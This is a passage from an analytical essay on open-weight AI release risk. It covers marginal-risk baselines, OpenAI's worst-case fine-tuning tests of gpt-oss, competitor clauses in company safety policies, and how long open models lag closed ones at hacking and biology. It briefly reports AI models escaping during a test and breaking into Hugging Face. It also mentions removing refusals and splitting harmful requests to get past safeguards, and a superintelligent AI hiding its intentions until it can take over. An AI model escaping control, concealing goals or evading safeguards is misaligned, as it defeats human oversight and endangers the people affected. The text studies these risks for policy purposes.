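His evidence shows only that criminals could already get help with routine attacks from open weights. He cites an independent evaluation that compared Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from late January 2026, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were then about two months old or less. Kimi did well on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws, the skills that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. Both closed models also predated Mythos, so the comparison does not show that criminals could get what Mythos offered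 from open weights.

Whether the restriction on Mythos is pointless therefore depends on the skill. Open models had already caught up in routine hacking by June, so controls on closed models could do little more than inconvenience less determined attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, and Epoch AI thought the practical gain from using Mythos to find them was unclear. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, so the restriction did keep some of that ability from attackers.

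Uren's argument is stronger against permanent structured access than against Glasswing. If open-weight models catch up after a few months, restricting a closed model cannot permanently keep its capabilities from criminals. But Anthropic had assumed this from the beginning, and it wanted defenders to use the interval to make the same repairs that Uren recommends. The restriction would have been useless for this too if an equally capable open model had appeared before members could fix anything, but none appeared in the first weeks. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model to come close in capability, less than five months after Glasswing began.

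## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Structured access loses much of its value once anyone can download an open-weight model that does the same things. Developers who want to publish weights use this fact for an argument of their own. If people can already get an equally capable model, they say, one more will hardly change anything. The size of the change is the release's marginal risk:

marginal risk = R(world with the release) − R(baseline)

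*R* is the expected harm over some period, and the baseline is the world used for comparison. Marginal risk can be negative, because a release may help defenders more than attackers.

A release's estimated marginal risk can depend more on the choice of baseline than on the model. Suppose one kind of cyberattack would cause $100 million of damage a year in a world without modern AI, $120 million with only closed models, $140 million in today's world, which also has open-weight models, and $145 million after a new release. The marginal risk of that release is $45 million against the first baseline, $25 million against the second and $5 million against the third. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call the first a pre-AI baseline. The third is a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available.

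A good reason to prefer the $5 million figure is that the developer can prevent only that much damage by withholding the model. The other $140 million will happen whatever it decides. If a release would cause no additional damage, withholding the model only deprives users of its benefits. OpenAI was close to this position in 2019, when it kept withholding the full-size GPT-2 after a copy was public. Tse and colleagues still reason this way in their November 2026 guide, where they treat a model that only replicates capabilities people can already get as adding minimal risk.

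To use this argument, a developer has to show that the difference really is small. In early 2024 hardly anyone had measured it.

### Six steps for estimating the difference

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to estimate the marginal risk of open-weight models. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
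2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add risk beyond what those defences can handle.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Skipping a step can change the conclusion. An open-weight model can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the internet. An analyst who skipped the second step would miss this and could overestimate the risk the model adds. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over internet access in finding information for a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack.

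Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four of the studies, on phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons, had no evidence for the fourth step. The hacking study was the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues that proposed alternatives to full open release. Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot establish on its own that open weights increase the risk.

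"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) reached opposite conclusions about two kinds of misuse. It judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically. Attackers already had good tools, the paper reported no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open-weight model, and defenders could use the same models on their own code. It judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but people could adapt open-weight image models to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then run the adapted models on a laptop or phone. Victims had already been harmed, and the paper identified no practical way to recall the models.

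These findings date from February 2024, when Llama 2 was among the leading open-weight models. The low rating for hacking assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Zhipu's publication of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 put both assumptions in doubt, so the 2024 rating can't be assumed to hold for current models. The paper predicted that the risk would change as models and defences improved.

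The broader complaint about missing evidence has held up better. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, and Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations do not measure against a baseline. A test score of 60% does not show how much a release adds unless evaluators also know what people could do without it.

### From web search to rival models

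The two biology studies from early 2024 compared language models with the internet. Kapoor and colleagues allowed for a wider choice of baselines, including closed models. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) found broad agreement that people should judge the risks of openness against "existing alternatives such as closed models or other technologies".

Open-weight models became part of the baseline in 2025. In February, Microsoft published a safety policy under which it compares its models with available tools and information, including open-weight models. In August, OpenAI compared its open-weight model with three from Chinese companies. Such comparisons became useful as the gap between open and closed models shrank, because a rival's model is a serious alternative only if it is about as good.

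Each of these moves raised the baseline, so a new model of any given ability looked less risky. The higher baseline is reasonable if the world has changed, because a criminal in 2025 could use more than web search. But a reader who sees only "low marginal risk" cannot tell whether the model is barely better than a search engine or barely better than another dangerous model.

Some people still use the older baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025) first estimates what the risk would be without any language models, relying heavily on how often comparable events happened in the past. According to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, before considering safeguards. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently specify which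 baseline they meant.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raised the further problem of whether a company's own earlier models belong in the baseline. If they do, a company that published a dangerous model last year can cite it to argue that its next one adds little risk.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out the most detailed public comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier developers tested the wrong thing when they reported how often a model refused harmful requests, because an attacker with the weights can remove the refusals. In its worst-case testing, OpenAI instead modified the model for harm and then measured what it could do. It assumed a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget of more than a million dollars,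 who could improve gpt-oss but could not build such a model from scratch.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two main questions. The first is whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level OpenAI calls High in biology or hacking. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The second question is whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. The answers can differ, because the first open-weight model to reach High might be only slightly better than its rivals, and a model far ahead of its rivals might still fall short of High.

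For biology, the researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point ahead | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek |
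| Long answers about biological threats | Behind | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Fixing experiments from unpublished protocols | Behind | Clearly ahead |
| Average of four tests run with SecureBio | About level | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, left Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking out of its tests because they were released after the analysis was complete.

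The hacking results were weaker. OpenAI used contest puzzles in which a player breaks into a small system to find hidden text, and simulated networks that require a longer attack. The modified model scored below o3 on all of these tests and hardly better than the original gpt-oss. In the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. Someone searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

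OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in either field. The researchers inferred that gpt-oss might add a little new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. These findings contributed to the decision to publish.

OpenAI did not modify the rival models, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them and probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added, which strengthens that conclusion. The conclusion is weaker because the researchers used small training sets and simple tools, and a more inventive attacker might get further. They also counted only test scores, whereas an attacker may prefer one of two equally able models because it is easier to run or makes fewer errors.

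The hacking results do not answer the second question, because o3 was the only outside model in that comparison. OpenAI could still reasonably clear gpt-oss on hacking risk, but it did so because the model was weak at hacking, not because open-weight rivals were just as good.

A small difference between models also does not show that any of them is safe. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that on practical biological knowledge, the best open and closed models were within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach the High level without any single large step.

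### Equal capability, unequal safeguards

The comparison with o3 showed that gpt-oss was not more capable overall, but the release could still have given criminals something new, because the o3 they could use came with refusals and monitoring. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, which represented the most that someone might extract from the public model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. If the public model's safeguards stopped most people from extracting that much, this baseline was too high and made the marginal risk look too small.

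The choice of baseline can make a large difference to the estimated marginal risk. Suppose 100 people want to misuse an ability of a closed model, and the safeguards let five of them succeed. If someone then publishes an open-weight model with the same ability, all 100 can misuse it. The release doesn't raise the best available test score, but it multiplies the number of successful misusers by 20. If the safeguards had let 60 succeed, the number would rise by only two thirds.

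Real safeguards vary about this widely. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked every hacking task when an unverified user first asked, so an open-weight model of equal ability would have helped that user a great deal. The young man in Uren's article would have gained much less from open weights, because he could already get past closed models' refusals by rewording his requests. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed models are safe, and wanted analysts to test a closed model's defences before using it as a baseline.

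A comparison with another open-weight model mostly avoids this problem, since an attacker can remove the refusals from both. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba was therefore better evidence for releasing it than the comparison with o3, even though o3 was the stronger model.

The second company to publish an open-weight model at a given level has a much better marginal-risk case than the first. The first has no open-weight equal to point to, only closed models, and the strength of that comparison depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work. When Zhipu published GLM-5.3, it could point to Kimi K3 as an equal in general ability, but not in exploiting software flaws. A short lag behind closed models does not make up for the lack of an open-weight equal.

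### Small steps that add up

Even an accurate estimate of marginal risk can mislead people if they look at one release at a time. Suppose the risk of an attack starts at 100 units, and each of five releases raises the existing risk by 10%.

| Release | Risk afterwards | Increase over the world just before | Increase over the original world |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 121 | 10% | 21% |
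| Third | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 161 | 10% | 61% |

A rule that forbids any release adding more than 10% to the risk would allow all five releases but block a single release that raised the risk by 61%. A company could therefore comply by publishing smaller improvements more often. If five companies each published one such model a year, the full 61% increase would happen within twelve months.

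The 10% is only for illustration, since nobody has measured such a figure for any real release. Percentages can also exaggerate a risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more extra deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, and recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms.

Alaga and Chen's main objection to post-AI baselines is that every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about open-weight releases in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) also thought the danger was greatest for open weights. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, calls this "risk creep", so the companies and their critics largely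 agree that it could happen.

The remedy is more disputed. One option is to keep a fixed baseline, such as the world of 2023. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that established industries use stable baselines while AI companies use shifting ones. The Frontier Model Forum replies that a fixed baseline would put careful developers at a disadvantage if others went ahead with weaker safeguards, and would ignore changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI.

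A fixed baseline can also wrongly attribute risk to a release that adds none. Suppose a sixth company publishes a model that adds no risk, leaving the total at 161. Measured against the original world, its release still shows an increase of 61%, although stopping it would not lower the risk. A company deciding about one model needs the moving baseline, because it measures what that decision would change. The fixed baseline measures how dangerous the world has become, which a government needs to know when deciding whether the present course is acceptable.

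The total can be recovered from the moving-baseline figures in the table. Measured in the original units, the five increases are 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3 and 14.6, which add up to 61. But somebody has to add them up, and no single company is responsible for doing so.

Marginal risk calculations fail when companies count releases that have not happened yet. Suppose two companies are about to publish equivalent models, and publishing either or both would raise the risk by 30. Each expects the other to publish and concludes that its own release adds nothing. Both then publish, and neither company's assessment includes the increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to do so. A safer rule would count only models that people can already download, though it would still leave a problem when two companies publish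 on the same day.

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The third recommendation is the hardest to follow for open weights. Nobody can withdraw the five models in the table, so most of the reduction would have to come from better defences, and a short lag between closed and open models leaves less time to build them.

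### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Companies also use marginal risk to decide how much protection their closed models need. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), looked at the safety policies that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

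| Company | What its policy provided in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk |
| Anthropic | It may lower safeguards if a rival has passed, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | It may relax security if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
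| Meta | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

Only the first three policies clearly let a company reduce protections because of what a rival has done. The other three use a baseline that includes, or may include, rivals' models. This can have a similar effect, because a model that adds little risk beyond that baseline needs fewer precautions.

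OpenAI attached the most conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic said that in such a case it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was much narrower and allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", in consultation with the authorities.

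The reasoning behind these clauses resembles the argument for publishing weights. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on one model protect nobody and cost money. Williams and colleagues accept that this sounds reasonable but doubt that companies can apply it reliably. A company would have to know how capable a rival's model is and how well that model's safeguards work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold.

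Even with perfect information, lowering safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The risk of accidents depends instead on how many people use a product. If one company's chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second company that drops its precautions exposes its own customers to the same danger. Similarly, if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second with the same chance roughly doubles the risk.

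Open-weight rivals make some of these problems easier and others harder. A company has less to guess about, because anyone can download and test the rival model and it is well known that attackers can remove its refusals. But GovAI suspects that switching from a closed model to an open one can be relatively hard. An attacker without the hardware or skill to run a large open-weight model may still depend on the closed service, and weakening its safeguards would help that attacker directly.

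The comparison works best for protecting a closed model's weights against theft. If an equally capable open-weight model is already public, a thief gains little beyond what anyone can download. Google DeepMind's clause covers this case. Williams and colleagues think the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to permit the comparison for security, but they find it less clear whether the code permits it for other safeguards.

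Companies could invoke these clauses often if open-weight models lag only briefly behind closed ones. If the lag is about four months, a developer whose closed model crosses a danger threshold could point, about four months later, to an open-weight rival with the same ability and weaker safeguards. Protections could fall across the industry even if every company acted in good faith. Williams and colleagues warn that the least responsible developer could set the standard for everyone.

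Other industries have improved safety by comparing new systems with existing ones. One European transport principle requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the rule becomes stricter as trains become safer. The same rule becomes looser with every release when it is applied to AI models that become more dangerous as they improve.

Courts may not accept the comparison either. GovAI's example is a worker who develops a fatal disease after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough. Each company can truthfully claim that the worker would have become ill without exposure in its mine. Some courts would hold all of them liable anyway, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a death they all helped cause.

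Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", as does *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July. In a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, someone at Anthropic argued that the policy had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that being honest about such limits is better than making promises a company will not keep, but raises the concern that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

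## The lag as time to prepare

Marginal risk describes what changes on the day a developer publishes a model's weights. How much harm follows also depends on what defenders did before that day. If a closed model can find security flaws that nobody knew about, its first users have a head start in repairing them, which lasts until criminals can download a model with the same skill. That head start is the preparation window:

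preparation window = date an open-weight model reaches the capability − date defenders could first use it

It protects people only if it is longer than the work takes:

preparation window > time to find the weaknesses + time to fix them + time to deploy the fixes

Some defenders get more time than others to prepare for the same capability. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, and Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. Glasswing's launch partners therefore had about 143 days with Mythos before GLM-5.3's release, and the organisations that joined on 2 June had 87. A company that could not use any comparable closed model had no such preparation time.

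These numbers depend on counting GLM-5.3 as a match for Mythos. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote in September that similarly capable models had "now arrived". But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills, while Mythos scored 165. If a model must score at least 165 to count as a match, the launch partners' window was still open on 23 October, after 199 days.

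### From "critical period" to "adaptation buffer"

The idea predates Mythos. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) modelled how capabilities spread as training gets cheaper. They treat an AI system's performance as a function of how much its developer spends on computing power for training. As chips and algorithms improve, the same performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same budget also buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first and have usually moved further ahead by the time others catch up.

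Pilz and colleagues concluded that the largest developers would probably be the first to discover dangerous capabilities, and that a "critical period" would follow before those capabilities reached malicious people. Governments could use this period to write rules and build defences, partly with the leading models themselves, which could, for example, find software flaws before weaker models could exploit them. Publishing a leading model's weights ends the critical period immediately, because nobody then has to wait for training to get cheaper. Some of the period can also pass unnoticed, because a developer may not discover what its model can do until many people are using it.

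Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling who builds and gets advanced AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They urged governments to work on adaptation as well, by which they mean reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent.

In 2025 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, named the critical period the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, and most people now use that term. She was replying to a paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing weights and adding safeguards.

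Toner thought this could not work for long, because it aims at a fixed level of capability. A government can follow the most advanced AI by concentrating on the few largest computing clusters. But to stop novices from getting help to hack a power grid, it has to control every machine that can run a good enough model, and within a couple of years that may include a gaming laptop. She compared this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

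Her alternative was to accept that the capability will spread and use the delay to prepare. Many of the measures she suggested don't need AI, such as training the staff of power and water companies or planning how the economy would recover from a large cyberattack. Her buffer can therefore begin before any defender has the model, as soon as people can clearly forecast what attackers will be able to do. Better forecasts make the buffer start earlier, and limited delays to open releases make it end later. The inequality above suggests a third option, doing the work faster.

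Toner acknowledged that this might not be enough, because the buffer might be too short or several threats might arrive at once. Someone might also invent a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She limited the argument to misuse by people and was much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

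### How long repairs take

Finding software flaws now takes less time than fixing them. A serious flaw found by Mythos takes about two weeks to fix on average, according to Anthropic figures relayed in *Project Glasswing Update* (eido-askayo, 2026). That average presumably covers only fixed flaws. By 22 May, maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, so the true average is probably longer.

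A patch helps only those who install it. Anthropic says that people who find a flaw customarily keep the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, to give users time to update. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the American government's list of those that attackers are known to use is 43 days, up from 32.

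If a patch takes two weeks to write and 43 days to install, fixing a flaw takes 57 days. On those figures, the organisations that joined Glasswing in June had 30 days left to find and confirm their flaws, and the launch partners had 86. But half of all cases take longer than the median, and organisations presumably fix flaws faster when attackers are already using them.

Many security flaws stay open for months. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports that the security company Detectify examined 1,293 firms and found that 86% to 97% of their unrepaired serious flaws were more than 90 days old. This snapshot exaggerates how slow repairs are, because it rarely captures flaws that are fixed within a day. It does show that a large backlog can remain after a three-month window.

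Installing patches slowly is also more dangerous than it used to be. Aspen Digital cites an average of less than a day between a flaw's publication and the first attack that uses it. Attackers can also use patches to find flaws. Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* by having GLM-5.3 build attacks from Firefox fixes that users had not yet received.

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) worry most about hospitals, water utilities and port authorities, which run critical systems with small security budgets. These organisations may not be able to use a frontier model even with access, because they have nobody to supervise the tool or check the results. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which organisations to help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install those tools. They compare a head start without this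 work to China's Covid lockdowns, which held off the virus for two years. Too few elderly people had been vaccinated, and the available vaccines were relatively weak, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended.

### A separate lag for hacking

To estimate how long they have to prepare, defenders need to know the lag for the specific danger they face. Raschka's 93 days and Epoch AI's average of four months both combine many skills, most of which are irrelevant to someone protecting a power grid. An open-weight model can be close to the frontier in general ability and much weaker at exploiting flaws, as Kimi K3 was.

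In July 2026, AISI measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones at hacking by comparing two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as exploiting flaws, attacking websites and breaking encryption. Eighteen tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited those with one to three years of it, and 19 suited those with three to ten years. The other eight called for more than ten years.

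At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best hacking models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also put the models into simulated computer networks, where they had to plan and carry out a long attack without help. One network imitates a company with about 20 machines. Attacking it involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and it kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 before stalling. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new.

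AISI estimated from these results that the lag was 4 to 7 months, compared with its estimate of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The midpoint fell from 8 months to 5.5, so defenders may have about 2.5 fewer months to prepare. The evidence for a decline is only moderate, because the two ranges overlap, the 2025 figures come from internal tests, and the 2026 range is based on two models.

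The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It considers the results from the simulated networks weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no human defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results cannot show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

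In AISI's study, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched only closed models older than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its result does not predict how quickly open-weight models will follow those jumps. Defenders need to know how long the lag behind those newer models will be, but nobody can measure it until an open-weight model has caught up.

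Barry gives a newer measurement, of GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It uses Epoch AI's hacking index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build working attacks. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

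Barry's estimate of six to seven months is longer than AISI's, evidently because Barry counted back from October, almost two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August. AISI counted from one release to another. By that method, GLM-5.3 was between four and six months behind those two closed models, which is within AISI's range. The Decoder reports a third estimate, 5.7 months, from the firm Lyptus Research.

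The three estimates agree well enough for planning. Defenders should probably assume a lag at the shorter end of the range, because a hospital that plans for seven months and gets four loses almost half its preparation time. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told executives to act within months rather than years.

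### Biology

Neither AISI's study nor Epoch AI's index covers biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, cites a general lag of four to eight months, based on outside data. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss give a hint about the lag in biology. The modified model roughly matched o3 on some biology tests less than four months after o3 came out, but it fell short on others, so the lag there was longer.

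AI models clearly have relevant skills in biology. AISI found that the best models have outscored biologists with PhDs on open-ended questions since 2024. It also asked people without expertise to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, which is easier than carrying them out. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet. If a tenth of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about a third of the AI group would have.

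Defences against biological attacks generally take longer than software repairs, because masks must be manufactured and vaccines tested, while a company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, which was exceptionally fast but still longer than any of these estimates of the lag. Toner's suggestions for biology, some of which would take years, include stockpiling protective equipment, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, and expanding disease monitoring.

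A better model may not make up for the lost time. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They are more hopeful about restricting access to what an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA. These controls can work even if the necessary knowledge is widely available, so setting them up is a good use of a short lag.

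For some biological tools, there may be no lag in which to prepare. Pilz and colleagues note that training AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. A small group could afford to train a specialised model of that size without waiting for the cost to fall or for a large developer to publish weights.

Toner believed the buffer for biology had already started in early 2025, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. The buffer has lasted more than a year and a half if counted from then.

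### Is 6 to 18 months a good balance?

When Anthropic announced Mythos, some people argued that an open-weight equivalent would arrive before the world had fixed its software. Nathan Lambert replied the same week in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, calling it "a total blessing" that open models take 6 to 18 months to reproduce what a closed lab can do. He saw no general case for stopping open model development, because the delay gives people time to watch the frontier while still allowing useful open models to exist.

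Lambert added that people had also feared open equivalents of GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that those fears had passed. He also expected a model like Mythos to be hard to run. He guessed that it had about eight trillion parameters and would need around a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, at a cost of about $10,000 a day, which would exclude most amateurs.

He also objected to leaving the security of essential infrastructure to one private company, and suggested that organisations could adapt open models to protect their own systems. An incident in July supported his argument. During a test, OpenAI's models escaped and broke into Hugging Face. Aspen Digital reports that closed models' safeguards then blocked Hugging Face's requests for help investigating, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead.

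Lambert acknowledged unknowns, including how much important software people could repair with a few months of private access and what they would never fix. This is the greatest weakness of his argument, because a delay is a good balance only if defenders can finish their work in that time, and he had no estimate of how long the work would take. Even a slow hospital might manage in 18 months, but the unpatched open-source flaws and Detectify's figures suggest that many organisations would not finish in six.

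The actual delay was also at the low end of his range. Lambert counts from when a closed laboratory first has a capability. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, GLM-5.3 followed about 194 days later, or a little over six months. Glasswing was announced 51 days into that period, so outside defenders had much less time to prepare than they would by Lambert's count. Hardware was also less of an obstacle than he expected, because GLM-5.3 has less than a tenth of the parameters he guessed for Mythos.

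### Waiting for a first serious incident

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, also opposed early restrictions, but for political reasons. In his August 2026 post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he estimated that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones and expected this lead to continue. If developers can keep the best closed models under control but open ones might turn against people, then people would see the danger in closed models six months early and could use those models to prepare. Closed models would still be stronger than open ones when the open ones became capable enough to be dangerous.

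For misuse by criminals, Alexander relies on a different warning, a first small disaster. He argues that the public resists measures to prevent a disaster but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, after a small one. Campaigners should therefore demand early action only where waiting for a first serious incident would be too late. He thinks this applies to a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. It does not apply to hacking, he thinks, because criminals might do billions of dollars of damage and governments would then ban open-weight models. In his view, campaigning for a ban now would fail and use up political influence.

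Biological attacks are a harder case for him. He notes that most people who have attempted them were incompetent, and that the median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. He believes an attack that kills two people instead of one would be enough to make governments act.

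Alexander himself gives the strongest counterargument. Attempts are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might be none between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. This risk depends on the speed of progress. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine more doublings. Suppose attempts happen at random, once every three years on average. If each doubling takes six months, the interval lasts four and a half years, and the chance that it passes without an attempt is about 22%. If each doubling takes two months, the interval is 18 months and the chance is about 61%.

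He answers that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention first. Both claims are plausible, but attention to hacking helps only if governments respond with rules that also cover biology.

Open weights make waiting even riskier, because a government that bans the next model still cannot withdraw the ones people have already downloaded. If the first attacker uses a year-old model, every better open model released since will also remain available. Waiting is defensible for hacking, where victims can usually repair most of the damage. It is much less defensible for biology, where the first serious incident could be very large and defences take longest to build.

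### What a short or long lag implies

The lag affects marginal risk and preparation in opposite ways. The table compares a newly released model with those people can already download, and assumes that the new model is no more capable than the best closed models.

| | Short lag | Long lag |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk of one release | Usually small, because existing open-weight models are nearly as capable | Possibly large, if the new model comes close to the frontier |
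| Time to prepare | Little, so defenders need early access and fast repairs | More, but only for defenders who have access and use it |

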